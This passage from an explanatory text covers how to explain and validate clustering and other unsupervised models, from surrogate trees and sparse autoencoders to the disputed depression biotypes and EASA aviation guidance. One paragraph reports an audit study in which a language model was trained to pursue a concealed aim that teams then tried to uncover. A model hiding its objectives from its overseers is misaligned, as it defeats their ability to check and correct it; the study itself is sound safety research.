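For example, the tiny X-ray model from the discussion of BiLRP has the coordinates lungs + 2 × text and text, so an X-ray with both features equal to 1 gets the vector (3, 1). Weighting the coordinates by the entries of this vector gives g = 3(lungs + 2 × text) + text, or 3 × lungs + 7 × text. Compared with a blank image, the lungs contribute 3 and the text mark 7, which add up to 10, the squared length of the vector. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the contributions always add up to the squared length, apart from a constant for the reference, if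 the attribution method is linear in the model and its shares add up to the output.

The choice of reference can hide a fault. If a hospital compares the X-ray with an image that has the same text mark but no lungs, the mark's share falls from 7 to 0, because the explanation covers only differences from the reference. The model still depends on the mark just as much. A hospital whose scanner prints a mark on every image could easily choose such a reference by accident.

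An analyst can also ask which training examples shaped a representation, rather than how much each feature contributed to it. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt methods that estimate how a model's error on one item would change if a given example had been missing from training. An autoencoder's error depends on both its encoder and its decoder, but users often discard the decoder after training, so they want to know only how an example affected the encoder. The result is a list of influential examples, which may be easier to read than a heat map when the features are pixels.

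Anomaly scores are sometimes easy to break down by feature. When a detector adds one term per feature, an investigator can see that 3.0 of the honest claimant's score of 3.1 came from needing an interpreter, and could dismiss the flag at once. The breakdown would not help the insurer find frauds the detector missed, and an investigator who considered needing an interpreter suspicious might take the same numbers as confirmation.

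### Surrogate models explain an imitation

A common shortcut is to treat the cluster numbers as labels and train a classifier to predict them from the items. The analyst then explains the classifier, by reading it if it is a small decision tree or by using an attribution method. This works with any clustering algorithm because the analyst needs only the items and their clusters.

Suppose the lender fits a tree to its four people and gets the rule "under 43", halfway between the ages of C and B. The rule reproduces the k-means groups perfectly. A new applicant is 42 and earns 90,000 euros. The tree puts the applicant in the younger group, but k-means puts them in the older one, whose centre is slightly closer (a squared distance of 2,743 against 2,772). The tree could not capture the small effect of income because that effect did not change the group of any of the original four people.

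A surrogate can also use the wrong feature. If the lender's file includes the year each person first opened a bank account, that column might divide people the same way age does, and a tree could split on it even if k-means never received it. Kauffmann and colleagues warn that a surrogate can introduce a Clever Hans effect that the original model doesn't have, or hide one that it does. For methods such as DBSCAN, which they cannot rewrite exactly, they recommend a surrogate that also works by distance, so that the two models are less likely to reach the same groups for different reasons.

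An accurate surrogate also cannot show that the clusters are real. K-means divided sixty evenly spaced ages, which have no natural groups, into people under 50 and everyone else. A classifier can learn that rule with 100% accuracy, but this shows only that the algorithm drew a boundary that people can describe.

Ofek and Somech (2025), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, skip the classifier and search for rules directly. Their program, Cluster-Explorer, turns each numeric column into several sets of intervals and looks for combinations of conditions that are common within a cluster. It judges each rule by three quantities:

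- coverage, the share of the cluster that fits the rule
- separation error, the share of the items fitting the rule that belong to other clusters
- conciseness, which is 1 divided by the number of conditions

In a sample of census records, for instance, it describes one cluster as people over 35 with little schooling whose relationship status is not "unmarried". The rule covers 96% of the cluster, and only 1% of the people who fit it belong elsewhere. The clustering used principal component analysis, which turned the rescaled columns into mixtures that people can't interpret. The rule describes the resulting cluster in readable terms but doesn't show how the mixtures produced it.

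Ofek and Somech tested Cluster-Explorer on 98 clustering results. The score was the average of the three quantities, using 1 minus the error. Cluster-Explorer scored 0.84. SkopeRules, which extracts rules from many decision trees, scored 0.72, and a single decision tree scored 0.58. Two popular methods for explaining classifiers, Anchors and SHAP, scored 0.35 and 0.32. Cluster-Explorer did best on clusters from k-means (0.91) and worst on those from affinity propagation (0.77), which can produce more irregularly shaped clusters.

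The scoring favours a program that searches for short rules with high coverage. SHAP divides individual predictions among features, so Ofek and Somech had to convert its output into rules before scoring it. A worse description can also get a higher score. A rule with two conditions, 95% coverage and 4% error gets 0.80, while a rule with one condition, 80% coverage and 30% error gets 0.83.

The 98 results also exclude the most difficult cases. Sixteen clustering procedures on nineteen datasets could have produced 304 results, but Ofek and Somech dropped any with a silhouette coefficient below 0.1. This coefficient compares each item's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and its maximum is 1. The filter would still have kept the meaningless split of the sixty ages, which scores about 0.61.

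### Clusters that a short tree can describe

Another approach is to build clusters that need no separate explanation afterwards. Moshkovitz, Dasgupta and colleagues did this in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) with a threshold tree that has k leaves, one for each cluster. Each branching point compares one feature with one number, such as "is age at most 43?", and the answers along the path to a leaf explain why an item is there. The tree has k − 1 branching points, so no path has more than k − 1 conditions.

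Their algorithm starts with k centres from ordinary k-means and builds the tree from the top:

1. It considers every cut on a single feature that leaves at least one centre on each side.
2. For each cut, it counts the mistakes, which are the items that end up on the opposite side from their own centre.
3. It chooses the cut with the fewest mistakes, sets the mistaken items aside while it chooses later cuts, and repeats the process on each side until every leaf has one centre.

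For the four people, with income in thousands, a cut between the ages of 26 and 60 makes no mistakes. A cut on income between 40 and 41 also separates the centres, but it puts B and C on the wrong sides. The algorithm therefore cuts on age, and here the tree returns exactly the k-means groups.

Groups defined by a tree are usually less compact than the best possible groups. For example, suppose twenty customers are described by two standardised features, with eight at (0, 0), ten at (2, 2), one at (2.5, −1) and one at (−1, 2.5). The best division into two groups separates the ten at (2, 2) from everyone else, with a within-cluster sum of squares of 14.05. No single cut on one feature can make that division, because one of the last two customers is above 2 on the first feature and the other is above 2 on the second. The best tree puts one of them with the ten, which raises the sum to 14.85.

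The ratio of the two sums, here 1.06, is called the price of explainability. Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and colleagues (2023) report in *How to find a good explanation for clustering?* that the algorithm of Moshkovitz and colleagues keeps this ratio within O(k²) for k-means, meaning that it is at most a constant multiple of k². For k-medians, which uses medians and adds up the differences on each feature without squaring them, the bound is O(k).

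Later researchers chose cuts at random and proved much better bounds. By early 2023, as Bandyapadhyay and colleagues note, the bounds were a power of log k for k-medians and k times such a power for k-means. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) then brought the k-medians bound down to

1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1))

which is about 3.1 for five clusters. It also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case when k is large. For k-means it reached O(k log log k). Other researchers had already constructed data for which the price must grow in proportion to k, so the remaining gap is small.

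These bounds describe the worst possible data, and on a particular file the ratio of the two sums may be close to 1. An analyst can check by running both methods and comparing the sums. The sums don't measure whether the original groups were useful, and a tree built from bad centres will clearly describe bad groups.

Bandyapadhyay and colleagues suggest keeping the original clusters and removing as few items as possible until a threshold tree can describe the rest. Among the twenty customers, removing one of the two awkward ones is enough. A program can quickly check whether a tree fits without any removals. Finding the smallest set to remove is much harder, but they give an efficient method that removes at most k − 1 times as many items as necessary. Removing items could suit a researcher who wants to summarise a dataset, but it suits a lender poorly, because the removed customers may be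 the ones who ask for an explanation.

Readers disagree about whether such trees count as readable models. *Explainable clustering* (Dewoprabowo, Stefanus and Saptawijaya) classes threshold trees with methods that approximate an opaque clustering, because the cuts follow centres that k-means has already found. But if the lender uses the tree to assign applicants, the path through it is the actual reason for the assignment. The path is an approximation only if the lender keeps assigning applicants with k-means and shows them the tree as an explanation.

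A threshold tree is only as readable as the features it uses. "Coordinate 212 is above 0.37" is a precise reason for placing a tissue patch in a cluster, but it would not help a pathologist or a patient. A cut on a weighted sum from principal component analysis is no easier to read. For images and text, the tree therefore needs readable features from another source.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find such features inside large pretrained networks. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder does not shorten its input. It turns a network's activations a, the outputs of its units at one layer, into a much longer list z in which nearly every number is zero. It then rebuilds the activations from that list. One common version minimises

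‖a − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where the numbers in z cannot be negative and each column of D is a direction of length 1, called a feature. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises the use of many features, with λ setting the balance between them.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4). Two features along the axes can rebuild them with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with a strength of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If that combination comes up often, training tends to give it its own feature. Another version, TopK, has no penalty of this kind and keeps only a fixed number of the largest values in z.

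A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, such as "legal language" or "names of rivers". This is much like naming a cluster, because the sparse autoencoder is itself an unsupervised model and returns numbered features without descriptions.

Sparse autoencoders also have the stability problems of other unsupervised models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The version that penalizes feature strengths was more stable than TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up a network's activity, but that people should not treat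 them as a complete list of what the network uses.

A feature that appears in only one run can still describe something in the data. For example, one run might learn a feature for dogs while another learns separate ones for terriers and spaniels. But it would be awkward for a hospital to justify a decision by citing one feature if a different random seed would have produced another reason.

Readable features also appear in untrained networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models with random weights. An automated procedure for describing features rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This can happen because a random network still passes on information about which words it received, so a feature can respond to a particular word. A sensible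 description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features, the sparse autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features. Real activations may have a different structure, but reconstructing activations well doesn't guarantee that the features are right.

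Results on practical tasks are mixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used the features to train classifiers on more than 100 datasets, including some with few or unreliable labels, where readable features ought to help. These classifiers beat standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind team reported that a simple classifier trained on the raw activations recognised harmful requests better than one trained on the features, especially when the requests were unlike those in training. The team then gave this line of research a lower priority.

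Sparse autoencoders have worked better for exploring data. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained them on text embeddings, selected features that predicted an outcome, such as which headlines people clicked on, and had a language model describe those features. On real datasets, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods they compared it with. The outcome data let them check the features, which they could not have done with the sparse autoencoder alone.

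An audit also provides some evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. Those teams could also search the training data and question the model, while the fourth could only use the model through its ordinary interface. The autoencoders' features helped, but the experiment doesn't show that they were necessary.

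Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest an explanation for this pattern in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). A developer who already knows what to look for can train a classifier for it directly. Otherwise, she can start with a sparse autoencoder's long list of candidate features and discard those that fail further tests. In a pathology model, for example, she might search for features that respond to a particular scanner. If she finds none, the scanner may still affect the model through something the sparse autoencoder missed.

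### How well the explanations hold up in tests

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. One way to test this is to change the features the explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's score falls. If the lender replaces A's age with 43, the midpoint, the margin falls from 1,281 to 21. Replacing A's income with its midpoint lowers the margin only to 1,260. The attribution passes, but it was almost certain to, because the test uses the same reference point as the attribution method.

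In the first version of their paper, Kauffmann and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on images of handwritten digits. They replaced pixels in order from most to least relevant and measured how fast the evidence for the cluster disappeared. An earlier form of their method beat two simple methods based on the model's gradient, which is its sensitivity to small changes in each pixel. It lost to two slower methods, but those had an advantage because they used the same reference image as the test. The researchers had also fixed the clusters to match the ten digits, so the test does not show how well the explanations work for clusters that an algorithm finds on its own.

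Wand and colleagues tested their explanations of stock-market clusters by training neural networks to predict the clusters from only eight correlations, the top one for each of the eight clusters. The networks reproduced 89.5% of the assignments on average. Networks trained on eight correlations chosen at random from the others did noticeably worse, so the features identified by attribution were informative.

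The 89.5% may be too high, however. Each day's correlations cover 40 trading days, and neighbouring days share 39 of them. Unless the researchers avoided splitting neighbouring days between the training and test data, the networks were trained on near-copies of many test cases. The sectors' correlations also depend on one another, so a feature can predict a cluster well without having strongly influenced how k-means formed it.

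Evidence about users is even more limited. Ofek and Somech recruited 12 computer science students and graduates, who rated explanations of 12 clustering results on a scale from 1 to 7. Cluster-Explorer's rules averaged 5.97, SkopeRules' 3.70 and a decision tree's 3.33. A description of the item closest to the cluster's average scored only 1.72, and participants generally found such descriptions too complicated.

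The ratings suggest that people with some training in data analysis prefer short rules to a typical example. But participants saw the coverage and error of each rule next to it, so they were partly rating those numbers. They didn't have to use an explanation to predict which cluster a new item would join or to recognise a cluster that had no basis in the data.

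## How to test a model when there are no correct answers to compare with

An accurate explanation of a grouping doesn't show that the grouping is good. A developer also can't calculate an error rate on data set aside for testing, because no labels show which group a new customer belongs in.

She can still calculate an internal score, which uses only the data and the groups. A common one is the silhouette coefficient, which Ofek and Somech used to filter their clustering results. For a single item it is

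s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Higher is better. For the lender's four people, the average depends on the units of income:

| Units | Split by income | Split by age |
|---|---|---|
| Years and euros | 0.95 | −0.47 |
| Years and thousands of euros | −0.14 | 0.47 |

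In both rows, the split that k-means produced has the higher score because the silhouette relies on the same distances. The score can help the lender compare groupings once the units are chosen, but it can't show whether the units were sensible. More informative tests compare the grouping with something the algorithm did not use.

### Comparison with data that has no groups

A developer can check how good the clusters from k-means look on artificial data without groups. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie turned this idea into the gap statistic in 2001. A program generates many reference datasets by spreading items evenly over the range of the real data, and clusters each of them. If Wₖ is the within-cluster sum of squares for k clusters, the gap is

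Gap(k) = average of log Wₖ in the reference data − log Wₖ in the real data

The developer chooses the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1 minus an allowance for random error. Since k can be 1, the developer may find that there are no separate groups.

Splitting the sixty evenly spaced ages in two cuts the sum of squares by a factor of four, because each half is half as wide and squared distances shrink to a quarter. The sum falls by about the same factor in the reference data, for the same reason, so the gap doesn't grow and the method gives one cluster. Now suppose the sixty people are three of each age from 20 to 29 and from 70 to 79. Splitting them in two cuts the sum from 37,995 to 495, a factor of 77. The gap rises by about 2.9, then falls with three clusters, so the method gives two.

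The test's result depends on the reference data. Incomes, for instance, bunch at the low end and trail off at the high end, so comparing them with evenly spread data may make the long tail look like a separate group. Some researchers use a bell curve as the reference instead, but incomes don't follow a bell curve either.

### Stability, and how to measure agreement between groupings

A developer can also check whether the groups stay similar when the data or settings change slightly. She might draw a hundred random samples, each containing 90% of the people, cluster each one, and compare how the samples group the people they share. She can also compare the groups produced by different random seeds or slightly different settings.

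Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so she can't just count how many people kept the same number. The Rand index counts pairs of people instead. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the two people together or both keep them apart. For the lender's four people, the age and income splits compare like this:

| Pair | By age | By income | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | apart | together | no |
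| A and C | together | apart | no |
| A and D | apart | apart | yes |
| B and C | apart | apart | yes |
| B and D | together | apart | no |
| C and D | apart | together | no |

The splits agree on two pairs out of six, so the Rand index R is 0.33. But random groupings also agree on some pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

Here E is the average Rand index for random groupings with the same group sizes. Four people can be split into two groups of two in three ways. One matches the age split, and the other two agree with it on two of the six pairs of people, so E is (1 + 0.33 + 0.33)/3, or 0.56. The adjusted index is (0.33 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or −0.5. The result is this low only because there are so few people. If the lender had 1,000 people in each of the four combinations of age and income, the same two splits would have an adjusted index of almost exactly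 0.

Instability is a serious warning, because nobody should treat a person differently because of a group that changes with the random seed. Stability is much weaker evidence that the groups are real. If the developer leaves out a few of the sixty evenly spaced ages, k-means will still divide the rest near 50, although there are no groups to find.

A measurement fault can also produce very stable groups. Suppose a health service has two clinics, and the scale in one of them reads fifteen kilograms too heavy. A clustering algorithm that uses weight may separate the clinics' patients. The same groups will appear with a different sample or random seed, and again if both clinics reweigh everyone next month. The pathology model Phikon-v2 had a fault of this kind. Its clusters followed the medical centres that supplied the slides, and more slides from the same centres would probably have given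 the same clusters.

### New samples and outside outcomes

To test whether groups replicate, the developer assigns people in a new sample to groups using the cluster centres from the first sample. She then clusters the new sample from scratch and calculates the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely the two groupings agree. A high value shows that the groups were not an accident of the first sample. But groups can also replicate because the method or the measurements produce them each time. A model that splits evenly spaced ages near 50 would do the same in a second sample, and a clinic with a faulty scale would record new patients as too heavy again. Replication is more convincing when the new data come from different equipment, staff and places.

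Another test is whether the groups predict an outcome that was not used to form them. Cancer researchers, for example, compare survival between tumour clusters. The outcome must also not have influenced the choice of features or the number of clusters. Testing many outcomes makes a false success likely. If a developer runs independent tests on twenty outcomes that are unrelated to the groups, at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%.

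Even a real link between groups and an outcome doesn't show that the groups are separate. People over 50 die sooner on average than people under 50, but the risk of death rises gradually with age. To find out whether the grouping adds anything, the developer should test whether it predicts the outcome better than the original continuous measurement does.

### Subgroups and changed conditions

The clinic with the faulty scale might also treat sicker patients. Its cluster would then have worse outcomes, and the grouping would pass the outcome test for a reason unrelated to weight. Repeating the comparison within each clinic would reveal this, because the cluster would no longer predict which patients do badly. Developers can make the same comparison by sex, age or ethnicity, which may also show whether an anomaly detector flags one group too often. They can only do so for recorded attributes,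 and results from small subgroups are unreliable.

Developers can also change an input condition that should make no difference, for example by weighing the same people on the other clinic's scale. If people switch clusters, the grouping depends on the scale. The inspection system that missed more defects after a change in image resizing failed this kind of test. Other versions include changing the units, reordering the rows or rescanning the same slide on another machine. These tests find only the faults that somebody thinks to look for, and a model that passes one may still fail it after the next software update.

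### Blind human judgement

People readily find a theme in a group once they know that a model put its members together. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues designed a test that avoids this problem. They studied topic models, unsupervised models that find sets of words that tend to appear in the same documents. For each topic, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people to pick the one that didn't belong.

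When people are asked to find the intruder, the word from outside the topic, in "nurse, clinic, goalkeeper, patient, surgeon, ward", nearly everyone should pick "goalkeeper". If the five topic words have no common theme, people can only guess, and about one in six will be right. The proportion who find the intruder therefore measures how coherent the topic is to a reader.

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models on articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. They also calculated the usual measure of statistical fit, which is the probability each model assigns to documents it was not trained on. The models with the best fit often had topics whose intruders were harder to find. A developer who chose a model by its fit could have ended up with the one least useful to readers.

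A cluster can pass this test for an irrelevant reason. In a version for X-rays, a radiologist might see five images from one cluster and one from another. If the five all carry the same hospital's text mark, the radiologist could pick out the intruder because it lacks the mark. Asking judges for their reasons helps, as does having several judges work separately. The test also measures only whether people recognise a theme, so a useful medical category may fail if doctors have not yet learned to see it.

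### Four subtypes of depression

The dispute over brain-based subtypes of depression shows what can happen when a study passes several of these tests but leaves one out. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have quite different symptoms and respond to different treatments. *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016) reported that patients fall into four subtypes, or "biotypes", with different patterns of brain activity.

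Their data came from brain scans of people lying at rest. If the signals from two brain regions rise and fall together, researchers say that the regions are functionally connected. The whole study included 1,188 people, many of them healthy, but the researchers formed the clusters from 220 patients at two sites. All 220 were in an episode of depression and had failed to improve on at least two antidepressants. The analysis had four steps:

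1. The researchers correlated the signals from 258 brain regions in each patient, which gave about 33,000 connectivity features.
2. They kept the features that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms on a standard depression scale.
3. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for a weighted sum of brain features and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. It found one pair related to loss of pleasure and another related to anxiety.
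4. They gave each patient a score on the two sums of brain features and ran hierarchical clustering on those scores. Four clusters gave the highest ratio of variation between clusters to variation within them.

To test this result, the researchers scanned 50 patients again after a few weeks, and 90% stayed in the same biotype, compared with about 26% expected by chance given the group sizes. They also removed the few features related to head movement, which can distort brain scans, and 99.1% of patients stayed in the same biotype. Finally, they used the biotypes to distinguish patients from healthy people in a separate set of 477 people, with 86.2% accuracy.

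The most striking test involved transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which treats depression with magnetic pulses to the brain. Drysdale and colleagues counted patients as improved if their symptom score fell by more than a quarter:

| Biotype | Patients treated | Improved | Share improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 41 | 25 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |

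Response to TMS was not used to form the clusters, so this is independent evidence that the brain scores carry information. But the groups are small, and four improvements among 16 patients are compatible with a true improvement rate from about 10% to 49%.

None of these tests compared the clusters with data that had no groups. The 86.2% figure concerned the difference between patients and healthy people, which could exist without patients falling into four types. The repeat scan doesn't establish that the four types exist either, because a person's position on a continuous scale can also stay the same for a few weeks. Drysdale and colleagues urged caution and called the four biotypes an initial solution.

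### What the re-examination found

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) applied the same procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. They kept 150 connectivity features, so that the ratio of features to patients matched the original study. The first two correlations between brain features and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97, which looked better than the original result.

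They then shuffled the symptom records 1,999 times, so that each patient's brain scan was paired with somebody else's symptoms, and repeated the feature selection and CCA each time. The shuffled data often produced correlations as high as the real ones, with p-values of 0.64 and 0.99. A standard significance test that ignores feature selection had given a p-value below 0.0001 for the same data.

The correlations were so high because CCA adjusted 150 brain weights to fit only 187 people, and because the researchers had picked the features that best matched the symptoms in the same people. When Dinga and colleagues repeatedly fitted the weights to nine-tenths of the patients and tested them on the rest, the average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07. Researchers can test a correlation between two measurements on held-out patients this way even though nobody knows the correct clusters.

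To test the clusters, they generated artificial samples of 187 people from a single two-dimensional bell curve with the same overall shape as the real scores. They clustered each sample and recorded its best result. The real data scored best with three clusters, but 45% of the artificial samples scored at least as well on the ratio of variation and 19% on the silhouette. The data were therefore not good evidence for three groups rather than one continuous distribution.

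Repeating the whole procedure with one patient left out also changed the weights greatly and moved patients between clusters. The original study had tested stability by resampling too, but only after selecting the features and running CCA, so its test could not detect instability in those steps.

Dinga and colleagues did not show that the original four biotypes are false. Their patients were more varied, many had only mild symptoms, and 18% were in remission from both depression and anxiety when scanned. The patients also rated their own symptoms, whereas clinicians rated them in the original study. A real pattern among people with severe, treatment-resistant depression might disappear in such a sample. But the original study had not tested whether a single continuous distribution could produce its clusters, and the Dutch data show that the procedure can produce impressive numbers even when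 there is no real pattern in the data.

### The reply and later work

Dinga and colleagues had circulated their paper before publication, and members of the original team replied with a preprint, *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018). They split the original 220 patients 1,000 times into 90% for fitting and 10% for testing. With 20 brain features, the median correlation in the test patients was 0.557. It fell as they added features, reaching 0.1 at around 190 features.

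The reply therefore partly supports both sides. Brain connectivity and symptoms do seem to be linked in these patients. But according to Dinga and colleagues, the original analysis used 178 features, and with that many, ordinary CCA fits noise. Grosenick and colleagues acknowledged this tendency and added a penalty on large weights, which raised the median test correlation to 0.735 with 160 features. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they used the same test patients to choose the best of 1,280 combinations of settings. They noted that properly estimating how well the model predicts would require another sample that had not been used before.

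They also argued that the Dutch sample was too mixed. In their own similarly varied group of 184 patients, they found links with connectivity for 10 of 16 symptoms, compared with 14 of 16 in the original patients, and the links were weaker. This is a fair point about the difference between the studies. They further complained that Dinga and colleagues had not directly controlled for differences between scanners, but the published paper describes removing the effects of study site.

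However, the new analysis tested whether brain and symptoms are linked, not whether patients form separate groups. A strong correlation would fit two continuous scales just as well as separate groups. Dinga and colleagues think such scales might be more useful than biotypes, because with biotypes a small change in score could move a patient from biotype 1 to biotype 2 and cut the predicted chance of a response from about 80% to about 20%.

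One result in the original study seems to support dividing patients into biotypes. A classifier using connectivity features predicted who would respond to TMS with 78.3% accuracy, and adding the biotype raised this to 89.6%. But the biotypes came from the two CCA scores, which also contain information about symptoms. To show that the grouping itself helped, the researchers would need to test whether adding the biotype improves accuracy more than adding those two scores.

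Later studies have found different numbers of subtypes. *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach* (Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2018) found three, using scans, questionnaires and other measurements from 67 patients and 67 healthy people. A study of 1,148 patients found two, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* found three in each of two datasets. That is better evidence than a result from a single sample, but it doesn't show that these three subtypes match Tokuda's.

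Different numbers of groups don't necessarily contradict each other, since two broad groups could contain four narrower ones. The simplest way to find out would be to run the methods on the same patients and compare the groupings with the adjusted Rand index.

Other researchers have moved away from searching the whole brain for clusters. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* started from a small number of measures chosen on theoretical grounds and found biotypes that responded differently to drugs and behavioural treatment, though it too advises caution in interpreting the results. *A cognitive neural circuit biotype of depression showing functional and behavioral improvement* used a cutoff instead of clustering for its main division. It measured one connection in 43 patients receiving TMS and divided them at the average for healthy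 people, with 26 below it and 17 at or above it. Other clinics can apply the same cutoff, and using it does not require assuming that patients fall into two natural types.

As of 2021, psychiatry still had no validated biomarkers for choosing treatment, according to *Resting State Functional Connectivity Biomarkers of Treatment Response in Mood Disorders* (Taylor, Kurt and Anand).

### A clinical subtype that has replicated better

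Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is sudden, severe lung failure in people who are already seriously ill. In 2014 Calfee and colleagues looked for subtypes of ARDS in two American trials, with 473 and 549 patients. They used latent class analysis, which fits statistical models with different numbers of groups, including one, and compares how well each describes the data.

The researchers analysed the two trials separately, and two groups fitted best in both. Patients in one group had more inflammation, were more likely to need drugs to maintain blood pressure, and died more often. Other analyses have since found much the same two groups in further trials. This evidence is much stronger than that for the depression biotypes, because the number of groups and their main features came out the same when researchers repeated the analysis from scratch on new patients. It also helped that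 the researchers began with a few dozen clinical and blood measurements instead of 33,000 brain features.

Inflammation may still vary continuously, with the model dividing a lopsided distribution in two, since latent class analysis can do that. The evidence on treatment is also less consistent than the groups themselves. In a reanalysis of a trial of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, patients in the inflamed group seemed to survive longer with it than with a placebo. A similar analysis of rosuvastatin, another statin, found no such benefit. Both results may be right because the drugs differ, but a doctor could not conclude from them that inflamed patients should get statins in general.

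### Which tests support which claim

To claim that separate groups exist, a developer needs to compare her results with those from realistic data that has no groups, repeating every step on that data from feature selection onwards. She also needs to find the same groups independently in a new sample, preferably one collected with different equipment. Stability under resampling is worth checking first because it takes little effort and can rule a grouping out, but it can't replace either test. By this standard, the ARDS groups have reasonable support and the four depression biotypes do not.

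To test whether groups are meaningful, evaluators need to compare them with outcomes that had no influence on the clustering. Any link should hold within each site and subgroup, and the groups should predict the outcomes at least as well as the measurements used to form them. For text or images, blinded reviewers can judge whether the items in a group share a recognisable theme. Changing the input conditions, such as the scanner used, can then show whether the theme reflects the subject matter or those conditions. The TMS results suggest that the brain scores used to define the depression biotypes are meaningful, even if the division into four types is not.

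Before anyone acts on a model's groups, they need evidence about the effects of that action. If a clinic had offered TMS only to patients in biotypes 1 and 3, it would have turned away 43 of the study's 124 patients, including 12 who improved with the treatment. Since all 124 received TMS, the figures also can't show whether patients in biotype 1 respond to TMS in particular or would have improved with any treatment. A trial that randomly assigns patients in each biotype to TMS or an alternative could answer that. The clinic would also need to check the error rates for different kinds of patient on its own scanner, and repeat the checks when the scanner or its software changes.

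Such a trial could justify a cut-off even if the data have no natural gap at that point. Blood pressure, for example, varies continuously, but doctors treat people above agreed limits. Dinga and colleagues point out that researchers have been able to adjust those limits as new data arrived.

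## What regulators and safety authorities require before use

Some organisations must satisfy a regulator before they use a model. Few of the rules mention unsupervised learning, and many assume that somebody can compare a model's outputs with correct answers. An organisation that can't explain why its model sorted data as it did needs to know what other evidence a regulator will accept. Aviation has the most specific guidance, although it is not yet law.

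### Aviation's tighter limit on unsupervised learning

Aviation engineers normally write requirements for software and trace each part of the code back to one of them. They can't do this for a trained model, because nobody wrote its parameters to meet a particular requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute called "learning assurance" in Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024). The developer shows that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. The paper isn't binding, but it gives manufacturers an early view of what EASA expects.

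The amount of evidence depends on an assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do. Aircraft parts have an item development assurance level (IDAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At level D a failure would have a minor effect, such as slightly more work for the crew. Air traffic systems have a software assurance level (SWAL) or an assurance level (AL), and on both scales 1 is the strictest. Issue 02 sets these initial limits:

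| Scale | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| IDAL | C or lower | D |
| SWAL | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| AL | 4 or lower | 5 |

The level depends on what people use the model for. Suppose an airline clusters its engines by their vibration patterns and inspects one cluster early, while keeping every routine inspection. A bad cluster would mostly waste the mechanics' time, so level D might be right. If the airline used the same clusters to postpone inspections, a bad cluster could delay the discovery of a dangerous fault, and the model would probably need a level that EASA does not yet accept for unsupervised learning.

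In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes build a part to a lower assurance level because an independent part would catch its failures. EASA does not allow this inside the component that contains the model, so developers cannot use it to avoid the limit.

EASA's reason for the tighter limit is that some of the methods for demonstrating compliance are less mature for unsupervised learning. Its example is the generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than it did in development. With labels, a developer can get a simple bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If she tests a finished model on n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate is within

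ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one. For 10,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, ε is about 1.4 percentage points. This assumes that conditions in use match those in the test.

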